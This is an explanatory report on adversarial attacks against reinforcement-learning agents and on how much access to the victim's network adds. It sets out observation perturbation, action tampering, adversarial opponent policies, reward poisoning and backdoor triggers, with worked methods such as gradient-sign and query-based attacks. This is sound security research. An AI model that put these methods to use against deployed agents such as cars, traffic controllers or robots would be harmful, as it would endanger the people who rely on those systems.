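# Oracle and non-oracle adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning agents: what access to the victim adds

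## Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents and the kinds of access an attacker can have

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a stretch of traffic. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward over time. Most modern agents are neural networks, and an attacker can often find inputs that make a neural network fail badly. An adversarial attack on a reinforcement-learning agent is a deliberate attempt to make the agent fail in this way. The agent under attack is called the victim.

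Some attackers can only play against the victim, while others can read its network as it runs. An oracle attack uses information about the victim or its task that a realistic attacker would have to estimate, while a non-oracle attack relies on estimates of that information or does without it. The access gap is the difference in success between two attacks that differ only in their access to the victim. Researchers measure it to learn how much the privileged information helps.

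### What the agent learns

At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the probability it gives to each action in each state. Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. Future rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum of these discounted rewards is the return.

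Two functions summarise how good a situation is, and Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the standard definitions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. So

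$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes a toy problem in which the agent begins in a state called Start and has two actions. One leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other ends the game with no reward. The return from Prosper is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 if $\gamma=0.9$, so the two action values at Start are 9 and 0. A half-trained agent that picks the good action with probability 0.8 has a state value of 7.2 at Start. These values are useful to an attacker who can interfere only occasionally, because the gap between the best and worst action values shows where a single interference does the most damage.

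The agent does not have the true values. Many training methods estimate them with a network called the critic, which is used alongside the policy, and these estimates can be wrong.

### Where an attack can act

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. A division into four places of attack is more convenient for experiments that vary the attacker's access.

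The oldest kind of attack alters the victim's observations and leaves the world alone. It comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels can flip a network's answer. The attacker works under a perturbation budget, typically a cap $\epsilon$ on how far the altered observation may lie from the real one. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}),$$

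which means working out how the attacker's objective $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each pixel and then moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. As Schott and colleagues point out, a false observation affects what happens next only if it changes the victim's decision.

An attacker can also change the agent's action after the agent has chosen it. In Schott and colleagues' example, a car chooses to steer at angle $\alpha$, but the wheels turn by $\alpha+\epsilon$. This attack doesn't require fooling the network, but it is hard to know which substitute action will do harm.

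Both kinds of attack require tampering with the victim's own system, which outsiders can seldom do. A pedestrian cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels of a car's camera image, but can walk in front of the car. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, therefore trained an opponent in a shared environment to make one particular victim lose through ordinary moves. In one of their games, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up, against 47% for a normal blocker. When the runner could not observe the blocker's position, it won 99% of the time, so the attack must have worked through what the runner observed rather than by physical obstruction. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, add a budget to this setting, in which the opponent follows the attacker's policy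 with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ at each step and its own harmless policy otherwise, as might happen if an attacker gained only partial control of the opponent.

The fourth place to attack is the training data. In the backdoor attacks that Rathbun and colleagues study, the attacker edits the records from which the victim learns. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some stored observations and, where the victim's action had led to high reward, replaces the recorded action with one the attacker chose. The victim learns to associate that action with good outcomes whenever the trigger is present, and otherwise behaves normally. The budget here is the share of training steps that the attacker may poison.

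### The ladder of access

What an attacker may touch is one question, and what it may know while deciding how to touch it is another. From least knowledge to most, roughly:

1. **The environment only.** The attacker can enter the same task but never meets the victim. It trains an agent of its own, works out an attack on that agent, and hopes the attack carries over. A model that stands in for the victim is a surrogate, and the carrying-over is called transfer. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that unbounded access to the environment is itself a rather unrealistic assumption.

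2. **Watching the victim play.** Inkawhich and colleagues take the environment away and let the attacker eavesdrop. If it intercepts states and actions, it can train an imitator that predicts the victim's next action. With states and rewards it can estimate $V$. With states alone it can still learn to predict the next frame of a game, and since the victim's moves show up on the screen, that prediction carries a trace of the policy.

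3. **Training against a frozen copy.** The attacker plays game after game against a victim that has stopped learning. Formally, the victim dissolves into the environment: the next state depends on the attacker's action and on a victim action drawn from $\pi_v$, so the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with unknown dynamics. Gleave and colleagues defend the frozen victim as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then leave it fixed.

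4. **Running its network on chosen inputs.** Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave this access to their attackers of the Go program KataGo and called it gray-box. Play reveals the victim's choice only in positions that the game reaches. With the network to hand, an attacker can test positions that have not come up yet and plan several moves ahead against the victim's likely replies.

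5. **Reading its internal state at each step.** Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, fed their attackers the victim's action probabilities, its value estimate and the activations inside its network, in various combinations, together with the state of the game. The probabilities give a glimpse of what the victim is about to do. The value estimate should save the attacker some learning, since in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss the attacker's value is about minus the victim's.

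6. **Weights and gradients.** This is the usual meaning of white-box, which Schott and colleagues define as complete knowledge of the agent's architecture, parameters and training data. The gain in efficiency is large. By their estimates the fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per observation, while methods that work from queries alone need hundreds to thousands of them.

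7. **Exact simulation of its search and randomness.** Some victims are more than a network. KataGo looks ahead through a tree of possible moves before it plays, so the network's first preference need not be the move it makes. One of Wang and colleagues' attackers sampled the victim's replies straight from the network, and another reran the victim's full search each time, which multiplied its costs by the size of the victim's search budget. Randomness is a further obstacle. If a policy picks between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an attacker holding every weight still does not know which one comes next, unless it also controls or can reproduce the random draw.

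These levels of access are only loosely ordered. An eavesdropper who cannot enter the environment and a trainer who has never encountered the victim each know something the other doesn't. KataGo's attackers could run its network on any position, whereas Casper and colleagues' attackers could read activations, but only in positions that actually occurred. Rerunning KataGo's search requires only gray-box access, knowledge of the search procedure, and much more computing. Two attacks with different levels of access may therefore differ in success because one played more games or used more computing, so the difference can be attributed to access only if the experimenters held both equal.

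### Knowing the task is different from knowing the victim

One kind of privileged information does not fit on the ladder. Suppose the toy problem has a state called Gate before Start, and Gate's only action, "enter", gives no reward. For an agent that always chooses well from then on, entering is worth $0.9\times 9=8.1$. For the half-trained victim, it is worth $0.9\times 7.2=6.48$. The victim's critic, if inaccurate, might estimate the value as 5.

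The value 8.1 comes from the optimal Q-function, usually written $Q^*$. It describes the environment, so it would be the same for any victim. An attacker could compute it without access to the victim, and might not find it even after reading all of the victim's weights. The values 6.48 and 5 depend on the victim.

Rathbun and colleagues' backdoor attack shows how easily knowledge of the task can be confused with access to the victim. Their theory requires the action values of the victim's current policy in the poisoned environment, which the attacker does not have. In practice, their algorithm estimates the task's optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, from the victim's recorded play while the victim is still training. Giving the attacker the true $Q^*$ would make this an oracle attack, since a real attacker would have to estimate it. But any improvement would measure how much not knowing the task weakens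 the attack, and would be little evidence of what keeping the victim's network secret achieves.

### "Oracle" and "black-box" in other people's papers

The work behind these experiments uses "oracle" in nearly the opposite sense. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), the oracle is the victim, an image classifier on somebody else's server. The term comes from cryptography and reflects that the attacker can only submit an input and get back a label. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs (ten images of each digit, say), collects their labels, and trains a substitute network on them. The attacker then shifts the inputs in directions that change the substitute's output, gets labels for the new inputs, and repeats the process. Finally, the attacker uses the gradients of its own substitute to make images that fool the original classifier.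 A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these images. In this report's terms, this is a non-oracle attack with a surrogate.

In a third sense, used in game solving, an oracle is a routine that takes an opponent's policy and returns a best response, the policy that does best against it. The "double oracle" algorithm is named after such routines. Liu and colleagues note that game-theoretic methods often have to solve best-response problems repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. This sense is relevant to attacks because an adversarial policy is an attempt at a best response to the victim. The attempt is usually imperfect, so, as Wang and colleagues put it, known attacks give a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is.

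"Black-box" is harder to define. Papers consistently use the term for an attacker that can't see inside the network, but they differ on what access the attacker does have. Papernot and colleagues gave the attacker only the victim's output labels and tried to keep the number of queries small. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker "unlimited black-box access" to the victim's sampled actions and trained it for 20 million time steps. That is under 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million steps used to train the victims, but it is a lot of practice against one fixed opponent. The black-box control in Casper and colleagues' football experiments was trained for 50 million steps. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the existing black-box method as training a surrogate in the victim's environment, which doesn't require playing against the victim. Wang and colleagues call an attack on a victim unseen in training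 "an extreme case of a black-box attack".

Over 50 million steps of play, a black-box attacker can learn by trial and error some of what a white-box attacker reads directly from the victim's network. The measured advantage of white-box access therefore means little unless we know how many steps or queries the black-box attacker had.

### Why researchers compare them

The practical reason is that an agent's developers have access to its internals that potential attackers generally lack. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defence because developers can use attacks that use this access to find flaws before release. Developers would also like to treat the result as an upper limit on what an outsider could do, but this is safe only under certain conditions.

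An outsider's access depends on how the agent is released, and it can change. KataGo is public, so anyone can run a copy. According to Casper and colleagues, Tesla had to open-source its Autopilot system in 2019 because of the licences on software it depended on, and a Tencent laboratory could then probe it easily. A company that offers its agent only through an interface it controls can protect it better, because it can hide the network and limit how many steps an attacker gets to practise.

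## When an attack with privileged access is an upper bound

Suppose a developer attacks its own agent with full access to the network and succeeds in 40% of trials. An outsider with less access might still succeed more often. The success rate of the best possible attack with full access is an upper bound on what the outsider can achieve, but the developer has tried only one attack, which may not be the best.

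### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The attacker wins if the coins match, and the victim wins if they differ. The game is a common test case for game-solving methods, including those in *ApproxED* (2023). Two perfect players would each choose heads at random half the time, and each would win half the games. Suppose instead the victim chooses heads 70% of the time, independently in every round.

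| What the attacker knows | What it plays | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the victim | Heads or tails at random | 50% |
| Five earlier plays | The side that came up more often | about 63.5% |
| The victim's policy | Heads every time | 70% |
| The coin itself | Whatever the coin shows | 100% |

The 63.5% is an average over two cases. With probability about 0.837, at least three of five plays come up heads, so the attacker bets on heads and wins 70% of the time. Otherwise it wrongly concludes that tails is more likely, bets on tails and wins 30% of the time. Its overall win rate is $0.837\times0.7+0.163\times0.3\approx0.635$.

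### The argument from ignoring information

An attack is a rule for what to do given what the attacker knows. Let $F_N$ be all the rules open to an attacker without privileged access, and $F_O$ all the rules open to an attacker who knows the same things and more. Every rule in $F_N$ is also in $F_O$, because the better-informed attacker can discard the surplus and follow it anyway. If $J(f)$ is the success of rule $f$, then

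$$\max_{f\in F_O} J(f)\;\ge\;\max_{f\in F_N} J(f).$$

An attacker who can see the coin could ignore it and always play heads, so its best rule must win at least 70% of the time.

The inequality holds only if the better-informed attacker has everything the other has. Having the victim's weights is not enough if only the other attacker has practised in the environment. Both must also have the same budget. For example, an attacker who sees the coin might be allowed to act on it in only one round in three and have to play at random in the others. It would then win about 67% of rounds, less than the 70% won by an attacker who knows only the policy but can use it in every round.

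The attack's objective must also match the measure of success. An attacker who alters observations might aim to change the victim's next action or to reduce its total reward, and these aims can call for different attacks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a short-sighted attacker who only keeps the victim from its best action at each step, while the strongest attacker steers it over several steps into a trap. If a comparison scores the short-sighted attack by lost reward, the result partly reflects the mismatch between objective and measure.

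Experiments can rarely meet the last condition, that each attacker makes the best possible use of what it knows. Suppose an attacker knows that the victim plays heads 70% of the time and responds by also playing heads 70% of the time. It wins $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ of the time, while the attacker who only watched five plays wins 63.5%. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares only the best rule available to each attacker.

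The same thing happens with real agents. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attacks on teams of cooperating agents, for example agents that collect food together on a grid. The comparison attack, which had more access, recorded 5,000 steps of observations and actions, trained an imitator of the victims, and altered each observation to make the imitator's preferred action less likely. The paper's own attack, Misalign, used only observations. It trained a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then chose alterations that made the prediction as wrong as possible, so that the agents would disagree about where things were. A third attack, Hadamard, used no observations and added a fixed pattern to those of each agent, with the patterns orthogonal to one another.

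In 6 of the 10 food-collecting tasks, Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat the imitation attack, although Andam and colleagues expect less knowledge to make an attack "typically less effective". An attacker with the imitation attack's data could discard the actions and run Misalign, so the best attack with that data is at least as strong as Misalign. The imitation attack wasn't the best one. It targets each agent's preferred action, which is reasonable but different from targeting the team's ability to cooperate.

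Giving an attacker more options can weaken its attack, just as giving it more information can. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) discusses an older method for finding weaknesses in poker programs, which searches a few moves ahead using a hand-written estimate of how good each position is. The method did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the size of the pot or everything it had. A perfect searcher would do at least as well with the larger set of moves, because that set contains the smaller one.

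### Exploitability, and attacks as lower bounds

The standard measure of a policy's worst case is its exploitability. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect player can guarantee a certain average result, known as the value of the game. In the definition that Timbers and colleagues use, a policy's shortfall is how far it drops below this value against the opponent who is best at beating it:

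$$\delta(\pi_v)=v^*-\min_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha).$$

Here $v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)$ is the victim's average result when it follows $\pi_v$ and the attacker follows $\pi_\alpha$, and $v^*$ is the value of the game. The victim's shortfall is $v^* - v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)$. The exploitability of a pair of policies is the average of the two players' shortfalls, but with only one victim, only its shortfall matters. In matching pennies, the value is a 50% win rate and the victim wins only 30% of the time against an opponent who always plays heads, so its shortfall is 20 percentage points.

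Any trained opponent leaves the victim with at least the minimum in this formula. The damage it does is therefore a lower bound on the shortfall, even if the opponent had privileged access. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact shortfall in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states, so only lower bounds are available.

The definition also limits what the opponent may know. An attacker who sees the coin wins every game even against a perfect player, so its success is not evidence of flaws in the victim's policy. For the same reason, Timbers and colleagues did not let their search use the victim's actual hidden cards, which a best response isn't allowed to know. Each level of access has its own worst case, and an attack run at that level gives a lower bound on it. The worst case also depends on the attacker's budget. Liu and colleagues, whose attacker controls the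 opponent with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ at each step, define exploitability separately for each value of $\epsilon_\pi$.

An attack with privileged access can fall short of the worst case. Timbers and colleagues measured the gap in some of their games, which were small or simple enough to have an exact answer. Their attacker learned by playing against the victim and could use the victim's policy while searching for moves. In a small poker game called Leduc, against a victim that moved at random, it reached 99.6% of the exact value when it stored what it learned in a table and 86% when it used a neural network. In a much larger two-player form of Texas hold'em, against a victim that always calls, it won 1.61 big blinds per game (the big blind is a forced bet), or 69% of the 2.33 that the best possible response wins.

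Against a victim that always calls, the older poker search found 99% of the victim's exploitability, because its hand-written estimate happened to describe such a player. Against a victim that moved at random, the older search found 65% and the learned attack found 99%. A developer who had run only one of the two attacks would have thought one of these victims about a third less exploitable than it was, even with access to the victim's policy.

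Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how hard an attack was to learn, for instance how much training it took.

### Where real upper bounds come from

If a failed oracle attack cannot give an upper bound, something else has to. For a small enough task, researchers can compute the worst case exactly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, show how to do so when the attacker may replace the real state $s$ with any false one from an allowed set $B(s)$. The victim's value under the strongest such attack satisfies

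$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and $R$ the reward. To solve it, one starts with any guess for $V$, tries every allowed false observation in every state, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats until the values stop changing. The victim enters the equation only through $\pi$, so its weights and activations matter only because they determine its action probabilities. The environment enters through $p$ and $R$, so the weights alone are not enough to solve the equation.

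Larger tasks need a proof that covers every attack at once. Liu and colleagues prove one for their partly controlled opponent. If the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no choice of adversarial policy can change the victim's expected return by more than

$$\frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This holds however much the attacker knew about the victim when it chose the policy. With $\gamma=0.9$, the return can be at most 10, and an attacker who controls the opponent in 1% of steps can lower it by at most 2. At 5% the bound is 10, so even a total loss of return is possible under it. Guarantees of this kind are safe to rely on but often too weak to be useful, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may be loose, particularly when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

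### What access can add against a fixed victim

Extra knowledge cannot hurt the best attack, as shown above, but in one common setting it does not help either, given enough training.

Suppose the victim has stopped learning, has no memory, and chooses its action $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b\mid s)$. When the attacker takes action $a$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$P_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

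The attacker faces an ordinary one-player problem, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, and at least one optimal policy for such a problem depends only on the current state.

Suppose the attacker also sees a signal $m(s)$ from inside the victim, such as its value estimate, activations or action probabilities. The attacker's policy can then be any function $f(s,m(s))$. If $m(s)$ is determined by $s$, this is still a function of $s$, so the attacker gains no new policies and the best it can do is unchanged. In Casper and colleagues' formal description, the internal signal is a function of the state in this way, and their victims were fixed.

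The same reasoning applies to attackers who alter observations, except that the attacker's "action" is the false observation it shows the victim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such an attacker by trial and error without access to the victim's gradients, and it did more damage than earlier attacks that mostly relied on them. They describe it as "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best attack.

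Access can still make the best attack easier to find. In an Atari game, an attacker who learns false observations directly has to choose a whole image at each step, although the victim has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues used their knowledge of the victim's network to split the job in two. One part learns which way to push the victim's action probabilities, and the other computes an image that pushes them that way. They prove that a perfect solution to this smaller problem is also a strongest attack on the original one. The black-box method they tested against has the same guarantee, so a difference between the two methods' results reflects how close each came to a strongest attack. Their white-box attack did more damage in three of four simulated-robot tasks. In the fourth, HalfCheetah, the victim's average reward fell from 7,117 to −356 under the white-box attack and to −660 under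 the black-box one, though both results varied by several hundred points between episodes.

Casper and colleagues' football results also seem to show a difference in training speed. Their best white-box attackers did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million. The white-box attackers were still ahead at the end of training, but if the attackers could see the full state, enough further training should in principle close the gap.

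The conclusion depends on the attacker seeing the full state. If the victim sees something the attacker can't, the victim's internal signals can reveal it. A poker program's action probabilities depend on its hidden cards, so an attacker who reads those probabilities learns more about the cards than is visible at the table. Even the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked are a borderline case. Each robot observed the joint positions of both bodies but the velocities and contact forces of only its own, so reading the victim's activations might have given an attacker new information as well as saving it time.

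When the victim has memory, access to it can also raise the best result an attacker can achieve. Suppose that in matching pennies the victim always plays the opposite of its previous coin. An attacker who considers each round on its own wins at most half the time, because heads and tails come up equally often. An attacker who can read the victim's memory wins every round after the first, but so does one who remembers the victim's last coin. Reading the memory adds nothing if the attacker saw everything that went into it and can remember it too. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the victims were LSTMs, networks that carry information from one step to the next.

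Some signals reveal a random choice that the victim has already made. Such a signal depends on the action $b$ as well as on the state, so it does give the attacker new policies. If $u(a,b)$ is the attacker's payoff in a single round, then

$$\sum_b \pi_v(b)\max_a u(a,b)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_b \pi_v(b)\,u(a,b).$$

The attacker on the left side sees $b$ before picking the best reply, while the attacker on the right has to pick one reply in advance. In the coin game the two sides are 100% and 70%, so an attacker that can't see $b$ can't exceed 70%, however much it practices. Casper and colleagues' attackers did not have this advantage, since they saw the victim's action probabilities but not the action drawn from them. For a fully deterministic victim the two sides are equal, because the action is a function of the state.

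Finally, an attacker may have no chance to train against the victim. In the black-box setting of *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker must attack a surrogate trained in the normal environment, perhaps with a different learning algorithm from the victim's. More training makes the surrogate better at the task but not necessarily more like the victim, so an attack can work perfectly on the surrogate and still miss weaknesses that only the victim has. In this setting, access to the victim can help a great deal, even when the victim is fixed and has no memory and nothing hidden.

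### How much of the gap estimation recovers

A developer deciding whether to keep an agent's network secret needs to know how much an outsider could work out anyway. Let $W_0$ be the success of an attack that uses no information about the victim, $W_E$ the success of one that estimates the information, and $W_O$ the success of one that has it. The access gap between having the information and doing without it is $W_O-W_0$. Estimation recovers the share

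$$\rho=\frac{W_E-W_0}{W_O-W_0}.$$

In matching pennies, the gap is 20 points for an oracle that knows the victim's policy. An attacker that estimates the policy from five observed plays gains 13.5 of those points, so $\rho$ is about 67% and an access gap of 6.5 points remains between it and the oracle. One observed play would recover 40% of the 20 points and 25 plays would recover about 96%, so keeping the policy secret protects this victim only until an attacker has watched it for a while.

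The choice of oracle makes a large difference. If the oracle is the attacker who sees the coin, the gap is 50 points, and the same five plays recover only 27% of it. Watching forever would recover 40%, or 20 points. The other 30 points come from the victim's random choice in the current round, which an attacker cannot learn from its past play. A paper that compared its estimating attack only with this oracle might conclude that hiding the policy is very effective, even though most of the remaining gap would persist if the attacker knew the policy.

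The share also depends on the victim. If the victim plays heads 55% of the time, knowing this is worth only 5 points. An attacker who sees five plays recovers less than one of those points, or about 19%, because such a small bias is hard to detect.

When the conditions for a fair comparison hold, a share above 100% means that the oracle attack was poorly designed or trained too little, or that the measurements were noisy. The attacker who knew the policy but played heads only 70% of the time won 58%, a gain of 8 points over guessing. Measured against that attacker, observing five plays would appear to recover about 170% of the gap. A share below 100% doesn't prove that the oracle attack was strong, because both attacks may be well short of their best. White-box attacks that follow gradients, for example, can fail because the gradients are uninformative.

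Giving both attackers the same method and changing only its inputs reduces the problem. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) does this for attacks that alter a victim's rewards during training so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. Both attackers solve the same optimisation problem, but the white-box attacker is given the true parameters of the environment, while the black-box attacker estimates them from data it gathers by first making light changes to the rewards. This is much closer to a clean measurement, although the black-box version also needs approximations to run at all, and these may make it less successful. However, the parameters describe the task rather than the victim, so the gap between the two attackers shows the effect of not knowing the environment.

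## Atari players: attacking the victim's own network or a substitute

Some of the first attacks on trained agents targeted Atari players, which choose their moves from the screen image. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered these images, computing the changes from either the victim's own network or a substitute trained on the same game. They kept the method and the perturbation budget the same, so a difference in the victim's score reflects which network they used.

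### Computing an attack from a policy

The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. If the network is linear for small changes, changing each pixel by $\eta_i$ raises the attacker's loss by $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$, where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises with pixel $i$. With changes limited to $\epsilon$ per pixel, the loss therefore rises most when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. Huang and colleagues used the loss $-\log\pi(a^*\mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $a^*$ is the action that the network prefers. The attacker does not need to know the right action, because the method relies on a well-trained victim's preferred action being a good one.

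Each input consisted of the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1. That makes 28,224 numbers, so tiny changes add up. If the average size of $g_i$ were 0.05, changing every number by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 1.4, enough to cut the probability of the preferred action from 0.8 to about 0.2.

One of the three training algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), needs an extra step. A DQN agent estimates the value of each action and always takes the highest. Its preferred action therefore has probability 1, and a very small change to the image almost always leaves it at 1, so the gradient is zero. The attacker gets around this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

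$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

A softmax turns Q-values of 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which shift smoothly as the pixels change. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax. The victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of limit on the perturbation. The $\ell_\infty$ limit, described above, caps the change to each pixel. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes. The $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change, so the attack does best by changing the most influential pixels as much as possible. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the $\ell_1$ attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the victim missed the real ball.

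### Three networks to attack from

The victims played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, Huang and colleagues trained five policies with each of three algorithms: DQN and two that train a policy directly, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). They kept the policies that scored within 80% of the maximum, up to three for each game and algorithm, and averaged every result over ten episodes.

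The best-informed attacker computed its gradients from the victim's own network. A second attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network's layout but not the initial random weights, so it used another policy trained the same way. A third did not know the algorithm either and used a policy trained with a different one. Neither the second nor the third attacker observed the victim.

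Attacks computed from the victim's own network did the most damage, followed by those from another policy trained with the same algorithm, then those from a policy trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even the last kind lowered scores considerably, especially at larger $\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not quantify the gaps, but they report that $\epsilon=0.001$ was in many cases enough to cut the score by half or more when the attacker had the victim's network. A change of that size is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Saving the altered frame as such an image would round the change away, so the attacker has to change the numbers inside the victim's software.

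The $\ell_1$ attack was the exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it did nearly as much damage when computed using a policy trained with a different algorithm as when computed using the victim's own network. A possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that any policy that plays Pong well has to follow the ball, so a fake ball may mislead all of them. The effect of thousands of tiny changes may depend more on one network's weights. If so, an attacker who is free to make visible changes gains little from reading the victim's network.

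Even the weakest attacker in this experiment could train in the game and had a substitute with the same layout as the victim, because all three algorithms used the same network architecture. Some combinations of algorithm and game, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one good policy, so there was no second policy from the same combination to use as a substitute. The results also cover only one attack, which Huang and colleagues chose for its speed, accepting some loss of success. A stronger attack could therefore lower the scores further, even compared with the attacks that used the victim's own network.

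### Eavesdropping on the victim

An attacker who cannot run the game cannot train a substitute player. Inkawhich and colleagues tested how well eavesdropping on the victim works instead. The victims played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and were trained with either DQN or PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a policy directly. The eavesdropper recorded 100,000 states at a time, trained on them, and repeated this for 2.5 million training iterations. It could train an imitator on the victim's actions, a value estimator on the victim's rewards, or a next-frame predictor on the screen images alone.

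For comparison, Inkawhich and colleagues trained a substitute player in the game with the victim's algorithm and architecture, and called it an "upper-bound baseline". The imitators did about as much damage as this baseline in every game, although their network was smaller than the victim's. The value estimators generally needed larger perturbations to do the same damage. The researchers suggest this is because rewards are too rare and variable for a network to predict exact values well.

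The value of a given kind of access depends on the game. The next-frame predictors were usually weaker than the imitators and the baseline, but roughly matched both in Breakout. There, the next frame follows from the current one and the player's move, so predicting it amounts to predicting the policy. In Pong the opponent's paddle also moves, and in Seaquest fish swim around, so the prediction carries less information about the victim.

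The imitator could in principle have done better than the baseline, because the substitute player never saw the victim.

Later work on other systems also studies attackers with recordings. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), the attacker sees the traffic on only one approach to a junction. It logs those observations and the signal phases the controller chose, fits a surrogate to them, and then falsifies the queues reported for that approach. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds its surrogate from recorded demonstrations of safe behaviour and adds a model that predicts how each action would change the robot's next observation.

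### Replacing the gradient with queries

An attacker who can run the victim's network on chosen inputs can estimate the gradient without reading any weights. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this black-box access, though Wang and colleagues called similar access to KataGo gray-box. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the losses:

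$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+\delta e_i)-L(s-\delta e_i)}{2\delta},$$

where $e_i$ stands for a change to pixel $i$ alone. An image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112 queries.

Large gradients tend to cluster in parts of the image, so Xiao and colleagues reduced the number by sampling. Their method tests some random pixels, keeps those with large gradients, tests the neighbours of those pixels, and repeats. Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and 100 rounds about 6,000, or 9% and 42% of the full number, and the attacks did similar damage. If the search finds all $S$ pixels whose gradient is at least $\theta$, the total error of the estimate over $d$ pixels is at most

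$$S\,C\,\delta^2+(d-S)\,\theta,$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the loss. The first term shrinks as the test changes get smaller, and the second is the price of ignoring the other pixels. The ignored pixels matter little to the attack, since altering a pixel with a small gradient hardly changes the loss. With enough queries, then, the attacker has nearly the same gradient as someone who can read the weights. Hiding the weights mainly costs this attacker time, and Xiao and colleagues class both the full and the sampled method as too slow to run while the victim plays.

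They also sped up the attack by estimating gradients on only the first few frames, computing a single perturbation from their average, and adding it to every later frame. In the driving simulator TORCS, this did nearly as much damage with estimated gradients as with true ones. Ten frames were enough for a strong attack in Pong, while 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60 in the racing game Enduro.

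Xiao and colleagues also trained an imitator on the victim's Q-values for all its actions. In TORCS, attacks using either the imitator or the full set of queries were stronger than those using a substitute trained in the simulator, even one with the victim's network layout. Inkawhich and colleagues' imitators, trained on just the actions the victim took, only matched their substitute. Q-values also show how close the other actions came to being chosen, which may explain the difference, although the victims and tasks differed too.

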